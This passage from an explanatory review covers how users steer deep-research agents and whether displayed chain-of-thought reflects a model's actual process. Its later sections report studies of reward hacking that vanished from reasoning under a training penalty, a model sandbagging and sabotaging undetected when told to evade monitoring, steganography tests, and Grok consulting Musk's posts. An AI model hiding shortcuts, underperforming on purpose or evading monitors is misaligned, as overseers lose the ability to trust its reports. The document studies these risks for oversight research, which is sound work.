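This suggests that a user's knowledge matters more than the ability to intervene. But with four people in each group, one unusually good searcher could have accounted for much of the difference. Ye and colleagues also don't report how the graduates would have done with an ordinary search engine, or with Gemini and a few follow-up questions. Some of the seven extra answers may have come from search skills the graduates could have used with any tool.

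A test with fixed answers also doesn't measure whether steering helps people work out what they want to know. One participant began by asking about interfaces that make machine learning easier to interpret. By the end, they wanted to know which fields the researchers who used to build such interfaces had moved to, a question that no plan approved at the start would have led them to.

Feng and colleagues made a larger and cleaner comparison with a simulated user. Each model did the same 100 tasks twice, once alone and once with permission to ask up to five rounds of questions. The questions improved the match with the target report by an average of 6.39 points out of 100. Weaker models tended to gain more. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 54.81 to 65.78, and GPT-5.1's from 75.59 to 78.97.

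The questions usually made the reports more expensive. A report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.99 without them and $2.22 with them, while the cost for GPT-5.1 rose only from $0.47 to $0.59. The gains may be larger than real users would get, because the simulated user consulted the target report to answer the questions. The agents also chose when to ask, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user interrupts.

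### Benchmark scores without a user

Yang and Weng's ResearStudio gives the user even more control. One model, the planner, writes its plan into a document that the user can see and edit throughout the run. A second model, the executor, carries out the plan. If the user presses pause, the software holds back all further requests to the models. The user can then rewrite the plan, correct a file or run a command, and the agents continue from the changed version.

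For example, the user might notice a mistake in a script that the agent is writing to analyse data. They could pause the run, correct the script and resume, without waiting for the agent to produce a wrong result.

Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio on GAIA, but nobody intervened in any of the scored runs. They give the result as 70.91% in their text and 69.70% in their table, a difference of two questions out of 165. The higher figure would put ResearStudio first among the systems they list, while the lower one would tie it with A-World. Both figures are slightly higher than the 67.36% they list for OpenAI's deep research.

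The score shows that a system built for human control can also work well alone. This is useful to know, since a design that constantly waited for approval might have done badly. Yang and Weng also write that collaboration "enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability", but runs without any collaboration can't show this. Among the limitations, they acknowledge that they have not yet measured the practical benefit of human involvement.

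They also expect the benefit to depend on the user's expertise and say continuous monitoring may be demanding. A typical complex run takes about 20 minutes and 25 steps, and a user who wants to catch a subtle error may have to follow most of the steps.

*InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third prototype did better than Gemini Deep Research on two tests of web research. These benchmark runs also had no user intervention, so the same limitation applies. The paper's evidence about steering comes from its two studies with users.

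### What frequent users wanted

Pan and colleagues first watched eight frequent users of deep research run a task in the product they preferred. If the product showed its progress, participants said aloud when they wanted to step in and what they would have changed. Everyone wanted to be able to redirect the research. One had seen an agent drift away from the task and said, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path".

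The participants also had trouble following the agent's work and finding the evidence behind a conclusion. Some couldn't tell how far the research had progressed or how one step depended on another. Pan and colleagues based three design goals on these complaints: make the process clear, let users change direction without restarting, and help them navigate the collected material.

Their interface has a chronological log, a diagram of how the steps depend on each other, and the full text of what the agent found. Users can stop the agent at any point and send it a message. They can also select a sentence and press "Trace". A separate agent then works backwards through the earlier steps, checking each for supporting evidence until it reaches the original source. In the invented free-bus run, a user could trace the claim that most new passengers used to walk, and the trace would ideally lead to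 the American surveys.

InterDeepResearch also shortens the history the model sees by replacing the full text of web pages with a pointer after the agent has written a note about them. Any mistaken conclusion in the note remains. One participant in the later evaluation asked for a way to delete earlier material, and another wanted to edit it directly. Either feature would help a user whose correction has made an earlier conclusion irrelevant.

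The evaluation had 15 participants, all frequent users of deep research. Each completed a task from a list and then one of their own. They gave the system an average of 4.80 out of 5 for making the process clear, 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.27 for navigation. Satisfaction with the results averaged 4.47.

These ratings are hard to interpret because participants used only one system in the study and compared it with their usual products from memory, after a guided introduction by the people who had built it. The questionnaire also measured satisfaction, not accuracy. One participant was confident that the final report was truthful because their trust in the agent had grown as they worked together. That trust could have come from checking the agent's work and finding it sound, or just from spending time with an agent that seemed cooperative.

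### SteER's rule for interrupting

Deep Cognition, ResearStudio and InterDeepResearch let the user interrupt at any time, so the user has to watch for the right moment. *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn et al., 2026) presents SteER, a prototype that decides when to involve the user. It explores a question as a tree. At each branching point, it proposes several directions, then either follows them all or pauses to let the user choose. The user can also suggest new directions.

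SteER pauses at a branching point *n* if

ΔEV(n) > C(n)

where *ΔEV(n)* is the expected gain from asking and *C(n)* is the cost of the interruption. The cost is

C(n) = C₀ × (1 + pausesⱼ / Tolⱼ)

*C₀* is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much the user dislikes interruptions, and *j* is the main branch of the research that contains *n*. *Pausesⱼ* is the number of times SteER has already paused in that branch, and *Tolⱼ* is the number of questions the user is assumed to tolerate there. SteER divides the user's total tolerance equally among the main branches.

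The gain comes from the directions that SteER expects the user to reject. For each such direction *k*, SteER subtracts the usefulness that would be lost, *Uₖ*, from the work that would be saved, *Eₖ*, and adds up the results:

ΔEV(n) = Σ (Eₖ − Uₖ)

The work saved is *Eₖ* = *N* / (*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of points in the tree that SteER would explore if it followed the direction to the end. Usefulness has three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

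Uₖ = Aₖ + 0.5Xₖ + 0.5Iₖ

*Aₖ* is the expected improvement in covering what the user cares about, *Xₖ* is a bonus for neglected subtopics, and *Iₖ* measures how much the information would differ from what the agent already has. Ai and colleagues chose the weights of 0.5 for their tests.

To predict which directions the user will reject, SteER puts a range around each *Uₖ*. The range extends above and below *Uₖ* by (1 − confidence) times the gap between the highest and lowest *U*, where the confidence is the model's own estimate. SteER predicts that the user will reject a direction if its range lies entirely below the range of any other direction.

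Suppose SteER is researching the effect of free buses on traffic, one of three main branches, and proposes these directions. The scores are invented.

| Direction | A | X | I | U | Confidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic counts before and after fares ended | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.905 to 1.095 |
| Whether new passengers used to drive | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.610 to 0.990 |
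| Rules for advertising on buses | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.045 to 0.145 |

The highest lower bound of any range is 0.905. The second direction's range reaches 0.990, so it could still be as good as the first, but the third's range ends far below 0.905. SteER therefore predicts that the user will reject only the third.

In the tests, the tree had three levels below the original question, with three directions at each branching point. These candidates are on the second level. Following one to the end means exploring it and the three points below it, so *N* is 4 and *E* is 4/5, or 0.80. The gain from asking is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

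If *C₀* is 0.7 and the user will tolerate three questions in total, each main branch has a tolerance of one. SteER hasn't paused in this branch yet, so the cost is 0.7 × (1 + 0/1) = 0.70. The gain is slightly higher than the cost, so SteER asks the user. If the advertising question had been a little more useful, with a *U* of 0.15, the gain would have been 0.65 and SteER would have continued without asking.

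After this pause, the penalty for another pause in the same branch doubles to 1.40. The remaining candidates are on the last level, where rejecting one saves at most 0.50. SteER always keeps its leading candidate, so its calculation assumes the user will reject at most two of the three, saving at most 1.00. Because this is less than the penalty, SteER will not pause again in this branch.

Under this rule, SteER tends to ask when it has already given a direction a low score, and it may not ask when its estimates of what the user wants are uncertain. Greater uncertainty widens the ranges, so they overlap more. If they overlap so much that SteER predicts the user would keep every direction, the gain is zero and it doesn't ask. For example, if it wrongly predicted that the user cared about American cities, it could give three American directions high scores and continue without asking. The formula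 also doesn't count new ideas that a user might contribute during a pause.

### SteER's results

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions with invented user profiles. Each profile came with a checklist of points the user would want the report to cover, and a language model graded the reports against it. SteER scored 85.70 out of 100. GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, scored 79.48, and OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research scored 75.72.

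Both competitors received the full description of the user at the start, while SteER received only the first sentence. But SteER could question a simulated user who had the checklist and chose directions that matched it. The answers therefore revealed some of the marking criteria, as they did in Luo and colleagues' tests of clarifying questions.

On other measures, SteER's lead was small or absent. It scored 86.45 for staying on topic, against 86.02 for the OpenAI model, and 83.04 for insight, against 85.01. The coverage scores are also only a rough guide to human opinion. Ai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the grader's scores for individual points and people's scores.

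With *C₀* at 0.4 or above, SteER paused fewer than three times per run on average. A simpler version, in which a language model decided at each point whether to ask, paused far more often. More pauses generally led to better coverage, but each additional one helped less. Ai and colleagues considered a *C₀* of 0.7 a good compromise.

They also had 12 graduate students compare finished reports for 20 of the profiles, without telling them which system wrote each one. The students preferred SteER's coverage of the user's interests in roughly 86% to 90% of comparisons. This is better evidence than the automated scores, although the students judged on behalf of invented users and worked from the same kind of checklist. The students never used SteER, so the study didn't measure how annoying the interruptions would be. The formula's penalty for interrupting is also an assumption, and nobody has measured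 it in real users.

### The attention that steering takes

A major attraction of deep research is that the user can do something else during the run. Steering takes some of that time, and studies of other agents suggest that it could take a lot.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer return a team of agents to an earlier message, edit that message and run the task again from there. The researchers tested it on two web research tasks from GAIA that the agents had failed. The records contained 71 and 90 messages, and each record was more than 6,000 words long.

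Six participants had 15 minutes per record to diagnose what had gone wrong. On average, they read for about 10 minutes before trying their first edit. Google estimates that Gemini often finishes a report in that time. Live monitoring may be easier because users can read each step as it arrives, but they have to keep returning to the screen.

A better display can reduce the effort. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to find details in the records of finished runs, such as which files an agent had produced. With the team's own interface, *AgentGUI*, participants took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with a standard display. The improvement is substantial, but 90 seconds is still a long time to find one detail, especially since the instructions told participants where to look.

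Finding details is also easier than noticing errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a set of three user studies from 2026, participants missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps and the summaries between them. The paper also tested a new interface meant to help people find errors. It increased their confidence more than their accuracy, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

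Steering will still be worth the effort for some users. The students in the Deep Cognition study spent up to half an hour steering and got reports about as good as Gemini's, but they rated Deep Cognition higher on whether the results were worth the effort (4.52 versus 4.08). They may have valued what they learned along the way, or enjoyed having control.

### Corrections that don't work

Even users who pay attention may not know what to change. In the second part of the AGDebugger study, eight new participants each had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer, and only two succeeded. All eight had experience with language models and had received a list of known errors in advance.

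Some reasonable corrections failed because they didn't suit the agents. One agent could take only one web action per instruction, so it failed when participants told it to visit three websites before responding. Other participants couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, because the agents' responses vary from run to run and the effect of an edit may not show until several steps later.

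Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the instructions for working with a web page. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the results of Wu and colleagues, in which models generally handled corrections less well the later they arrived.

Epperson and colleagues used only runs that had already failed, so their participants couldn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. We can't tell whether this happened in the Deep Cognition experiment either, because Ye and colleagues report only how many questions each group got right in total. The less knowledgeable group's one extra correct answer could have come from one helpful intervention, or from several helpful ones partly offset by a few that made correct answers wrong.

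Feng and colleagues' tests give clearer evidence of harm, since about a fifth of the reports got worse after the agent asked questions. The simulated user knew what the target report contained, so bad advice probably explains few of these cases. The agents may have asked unhelpful questions or used the answers poorly. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that none of the five research agents it tested could reliably revise a finished report in response to comments. Sabharwal (2026) found much the same in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, even when the feedback was specific.

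### Why people stop checking

Users have little reason to keep watching an agent that usually succeeds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. One said they checked a system at first but became "mindless" after seeing that it did a good job. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

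The team then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the defects when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general tests of their own that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

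Most errors in a research report are silent in this sense. If the agent presents a forecast as a measured result, the figure looks like any other, and its citation leads to a real page. Programmers can at least run their code, but someone reading a report about traffic in Tallinn has no comparable test. However, the experiment concerned code, and people used to judging sources might do better with a research report.

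In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the results. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, such interviews show that developers rely on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. The paper also cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task progressed.

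Similar behaviour appeared in the Deep Cognition study, although its participants were there to steer the agent. They took an active part in clarifying the question and choosing sources, but tended to leave the agent alone while it reasoned or summarised pages. One assumed that the AI could find useful information by itself "as long as I look at it". Delegating summaries saves effort, but the agent can make mistakes at that stage too.

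### Letting the system choose when to ask

Designers can answer many of these objections by having the system decide when to ask the user a question. Someone who gets two or three questions during a run doesn't have to watch the rest of it, and a direct question is harder to overlook than a line in a log. SteER's results suggest that a few well-chosen pauses can provide much of the benefit of constant questioning, at least with a simulated user who never gets tired or contradicts an earlier answer.

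Ai and colleagues also argue that the pauses keep users engaged and encourage them to evaluate the findings critically. They didn't test this, and Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews give a reason to doubt it. One participant said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". SteER's users can answer a question by typing the numbers of the directions they want, which is convenient but doesn't require them to examine any evidence.

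A system that asks the user only when it detects a problem will not ask about the errors it misses. SteER's questions are about which direction to explore next, so they could prevent an irrelevant section on bus advertising but would probably not expose a misread traffic figure.

A second model could look for mistakes for the user. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a manager model that compares an agent's work with the task and prompts the agent to continue if something is missing. The task was to create 15 files from synthetic patient records. One check by the manager raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one small model, and from 92% to 98% for the largest model in the test. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the experiment shows that the manager can catch missing work but doesn't test whether it can catch wrong conclusions.

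### What could carry over to the commercial products

The results about attention are the most likely to apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, because those results depend mainly on people. A ChatGPT user who follows a long run also has limited time and tends to relax after several good reports. The exact figures won't carry over. The products' records are shorter than those in the AGDebugger study, so they are quicker to read but may leave out the step that contains the error.

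Knowledgeable users probably have an advantage with other agents too. A transport researcher is more likely than a newcomer to notice that an agent has missed an important study. ChatGPT users can add information and sources during a run, and this advantage suggests that interrupting is most useful when they have specific information that the agent lacks. The evidence for this comes from only two groups of four people.

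The sizes of the gains are much less transferable to newer models. Deep Cognition beat the 2025 versions of Gemini and ChatGPT by 31.8 points, and OpenAI has since retired the model that SteER beat. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the models that did best alone generally gained less from asking questions, so the latest models may gain even less. But those tests measured how well a report matched one user's wishes, which a better model can't simply guess.

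Users can't add SteER's rule to a commercial product, because the company controls when its agent pauses. They also can't add AGDebugger's most popular feature, which participants rated 4.9 out of 5. It lets users return to an earlier point and continue from there, so they could undo the step at which an agent drew a conclusion from the wrong cities. OpenAI describes how to send a message during a deep research run but not how to rewind the run.

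Users can imitate a pause by splitting the research into shorter runs. Someone interested in free buses could first ask for a brief survey of the cities with usable traffic counts, then request a full report on the ones they choose. This works even in Gemini. It uses up an extra run, but the user only has to pay attention once, between the two runs.

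## Whether the displayed reasoning matches the actual process

A user who watches a run so they can correct it has to decide how far to trust the display. A line in the activity view such as "Comparing traffic counts from official sources" would help only if the agent is actually comparing traffic counts and relying on official sources.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an observer might examine: the computation inside the model, the raw reasoning it writes, a processed version of that reasoning such as a summary, and the explanation in the finished interface or report. Each step away from the computation can remove or distort information.

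For deep research, the important gaps are between the computation and the raw reasoning, and between the raw reasoning and the summary. In the free-bus example, the agent might use a transport authority's forecast because it was the first search result. Its raw reasoning might wrongly give the authority's reputation as the reason and include a doubt about whether the figure was a measurement. The summary might then read "Selecting reliable traffic data", which leaves out the doubt.

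### How raw reasoning can be unfaithful

Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output. For a single step to be faithful, Li and colleagues require that the model's internal activity represent what the step says and that this representation help cause the output. A step can be true, relevant and well argued without meeting the second requirement.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

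| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation after the fact | The model has already settled on an answer and writes plausible reasons for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue |
| Scaffolding | The model needs to write text to reach the answer, but the words don't describe how it gets there | Alter or cut the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
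| Steganography | The exact wording carries hidden content | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance falls |

Scaffolding is the least intuitive of these. A model performs a round of computation for each token it writes, so writing a longer text gives it more computation, even if the text is uninformative. Cutting that text would lower the model's accuracy, but the drop would show only that the model needed the text, not that the text accurately described its reasoning.

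### The hint test

The cue test is the easiest to apply from outside, because it needs only the question, the answer and the reasoning. Anthropic used a version of it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. The tester asks a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint probably caused the change. If the reasoning displayed for C doesn't mention the hint, it omits the factor that probably decided the answer.

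The usual score covers only the questions on which the hint changed the answer:

F = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions with and without a hint. The hint changes 40 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of those cases, so *F* is 12/40, or 30%. The other 60 questions don't measure faithfulness, since the hint had no visible effect on them. Some of the 40 changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester repeats each version several times.

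Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without a description of the hints.

The finding is a concern for research agents because much of what they read resembles a helpful hint. An agent that finds a blog post with a ready-made conclusion about free buses might adopt it, search for supporting figures and describe only the figures in its reasoning. Logic puzzles are very different from web research, so whether agents do this still needs to be tested.

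*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a set of tests called MonitorBench, reasoning was less informative when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an extra condition shaped the steps along the way. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' study, paired users received quite different recommendations after very similar searches. If the MonitorBench pattern also holds for research agents, their reasoning may be least informative about the recommendation, which is what the user acts on.

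### Measurements from 2026

No company has published faithfulness tests for its deep research product. The companies do test the underlying models, mostly to find out whether a second model could catch misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments for this purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of steganography.

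In these adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed the model to hide something, and the same overview describes Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The tests therefore don't show that Astra routinely conceals how it does research. But OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for its retired research models, and a developer who built a research app on it and then moved to Astra would have had less reason to assume that the model had behaved properly just because its reasoning showed no problems.

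A model may also need less written reasoning to complete a task. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that Astra could complete a greatly expanded set of tasks without any written reasoning. Press reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. If a model compares two traffic studies without writing down the comparison, its displayed reasoning will be incomplete even if everything in it is accurate.

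Other companies' results are mixed. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic's audits of its Claude models keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models. Google described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of its earlier models but still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman also cite a more positive evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, which found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict how they behave. This can be true even when the explanations are incomplete.

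When Google updated its research agent in April 2026, both versions ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noted that this model had very strong control over its written reasoning, more than any model current in October, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request doesn't necessarily do so during an ordinary report, but a tester can't rule it out by assuming the model is incapable of it.

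Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none of them reports a set of faithfulness tests covering all three failures. The companies also define and measure faithfulness differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the products. The audit did not include xAI.

### Google's training accident

In October 2026 Google gave an unusually clear example of how training can make a model's reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

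These shortcuts are known as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. If the penalty depends partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives these results:

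| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by more than half, but its solutions showed more signs of them. Someone who looked only at the reasoning, in the first row, would have taken the result for a success.

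A rough calculation suggests that the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, it would have taken 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The number of open shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. That is much less than 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many of its shortcuts but in fewer or different words.

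In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although the runs were small. Even at the beginning, the model left out about one shortcut in nine, so the accidental penalty does not explain every omission.

Dragan and Popa use the example to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had deliberately applied similar pressure in a 2025 study. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward could make models more capable and better aligned when the optimisation was light. Davies and Bearman cite this line of research in warning that such pressure may teach models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

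A research agent could take shortcuts, such as citing a page after reading only the snippet in the search results. If training penalised the sentence "I'll cite this without opening it", the agent might stop writing it but still cite pages it hadn't opened. The reasoning shown to the user would look better, but the report would be just as weak. A list of the pages the agent opened would still reveal the shortcut.

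### From raw reasoning to a summary

Summaries introduce problems of their own, even if the raw reasoning is perfectly faithful. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which readers need to judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. They didn't test this, because their experiments used models whose raw reasoning anyone can read.

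OpenAI, Google and xAI tell developers how to request a summary of a model's reasoning but publish little about how they make one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI providers document, notes that OpenAI's reasoning models report how many reasoning tokens they used but return only summaries of the text. Google's *Gemini thinking* says the record of each step of thought always includes an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state and can also include a summary.

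*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a paper from outside the three companies, compared hidden reasoning with the displayed version. It found that summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the reasoning and sometimes misstated it, with errors that suggested a less capable model had written them. OpenAI also shows users the output of a separate summarizer, according to the paper, but the Claude measurements did not involve web research and don't establish an error rate for ChatGPT.

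When a separate summarizer writes the displayed reasoning, a user who sees a mistake can't tell whether the research model or the summarizer made it. For example, if the line "Confirmed that traffic fell by 3%" appears during the free-bus run, the agent may have confirmed the figure, or it may have written that the figure still needed confirmation. Interrupting the run to correct a mistake that only the summarizer made would waste the user's time.

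Researchers have also encountered the empty summaries that developers complained about. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and notes that the reasoning summary is often empty, although OpenAI bills for the hidden reasoning. The team did not evaluate the summaries because it considered them at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest of that reasoning.

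### Why companies withhold raw reasoning

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold raw reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. OpenAI also gave a safety reason in 2024, saying that a model's reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that its final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman accept both reasons as legitimate. They add that companies have similar worries about disclosing their models' architecture, which an outsider would need to know to judge how much reasoning happens without being written down.

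Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, regrets that companies hide it but observes that the reasoning of openly available models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see. The text can drift from ordinary language too. When OpenAI published reasoning from some misbehaving agents in 2026, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original. A user who opened the raw reasoning of a 20-minute run might find thousands of words like this.

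Google's accident suggests another argument for withholding raw reasoning, though Google did not make this argument about its products. A company that shows raw reasoning to millions of people will receive complaints about rude, alarming or embarrassing passages. The obvious remedy would be to train the model to write nicer reasoning, but that kind of pressure teaches a model to leave things out. The company would not need to clean up reasoning that users never see.

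Critics can answer that most of these reasons apply to publishing raw reasoning, not to letting outsiders inspect it. Davies and Bearman want companies to give raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers did this for a pilot assessment in early 2026, when they shared raw reasoning from their internal models with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access for a specific purpose. In the audit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all earned only partial marks for outside access.

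This would help establish how faithful a model's reasoning usually is, but it wouldn't help a user decide whether to believe a particular line about traffic counts. For that, outside evaluators would have to compare the summaries with the raw reasoning on research tasks and publish how often the two differ. They could do this without revealing trade secrets or dangerous text.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 essay, argues for more openness and recalls how OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. OpenAI wrote that hidden reasoning would let it "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". The company still monitors reasoning internally, now with Astra, and has added a parallel system for every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which would include web searches. This monitoring is designed to detect misaligned behaviour, not to tell users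 when the agent chose a poor source, so it doesn't replace showing them the reasoning.

### What readers gain from the reasoning

Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. At the end of Google's small run, the model's reasoning still mentioned more than 60% of its shortcuts. A reader learned something important from finding an admission, but much less from finding none. The same is true of research. A statement like "I couldn't open this page, so I'll use the snippet" is worth taking seriously, but its absence is weak evidence that the agent read everything.

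A second model can use admissions in a model's reasoning to detect reward hacking. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, GPT-4o monitored o3-mini on coding tasks. Although GPT-4o was older and weaker, it could be far more effective at catching reward hacking when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

People may gain less, at least from summaries. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 participants solved ten logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. Some saw only an AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning first, and some saw a summary beside the answer. Those with summaries performed no better than those who saw only the answer. A summary of research might be more useful than a summary of a self-contained puzzle, because it can reveal a missing source or a wrong region.

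The benefit also varies with the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a 2026 study by Algaba and colleagues in which summaries and fuller reasoning helped readers predict whether an answer was correct, but by amounts that varied widely with the reader's ability and access to the original prompt. A colleague who receives a report without the prompt may therefore get less from the reasoning than the person who wrote the prompt.

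A reader who has all the relevant material can still accept a bad argument. Li and colleagues had three models check a set of programs for security flaws, then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade the analyses. The jury received the program, the raw reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its full verdict on the smallest model's analyses was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses.

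In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters in text would make a program underestimate the space it needed and write past the end of its memory. The reasoning was visible, fluent and detailed. All three jurors accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it. The claim was wrong because every function involved stops at the same null character.

In the same study, the team tested whether one step of the reasoning mattered by removing the component of the model's internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. This is some evidence that the written step was connected to the answer, although the difference was borderline (p = 0.051). The model's reasoning about null characters may well have faithfully reported the basis of its conclusion, even if that basis was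 mistaken.

A faithful statement such as "this forecast shows that traffic fell" would help someone researching free buses spot the error, but only if they know that a forecast can't show what happened. Fluent reasoning may make a weak conclusion more convincing to users who know little about the subject.

### Two discoveries in Grok

Displayed reasoning has also exposed a company's instructions to its model. In February 2025, users reading Grok's reasoning found an instruction, which xAI had not announced, about how to treat sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. It was in the system prompt, the standing text that a company gives a model before the user's question.

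xAI confirmed the essentials. In a now-deleted post that Willison (2026) reproduces on a blog page about xAI, the company's Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to an employee who had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin added that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected, because users should be able to see what it was asking Grok to do.

The confirmation matters because a model can misquote or invent its instructions. Reasoning that mentions a rule about Musk is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the rule exists. Such a rule would be serious in a research product because it could remove a whole class of sources before the user saw any list, and every remaining citation might still be accurate.

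The second discovery, made in July 2025 just after the release of Grok 4, was that the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering users who asked for its opinion on a controversial topic. Willison recorded one of the queries, `from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)`. Grok 4's raw reasoning was hidden, but the search revealed the behaviour.

According to xAI's explanation on 15 July, the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion. It also identified xAI as its developer, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

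No one could have inferred that explanation from the search log alone, because the log was equally compatible with a hidden instruction to consult Musk, which would have been much more damaging. xAI's account is plausible, and the company could read reasoning that users could not, but it was also explaining an incident that had embarrassed it.

Published prompts can be incomplete, so this kind of evidence is still needed. That same month, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history.

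### Why a logged query is stronger evidence

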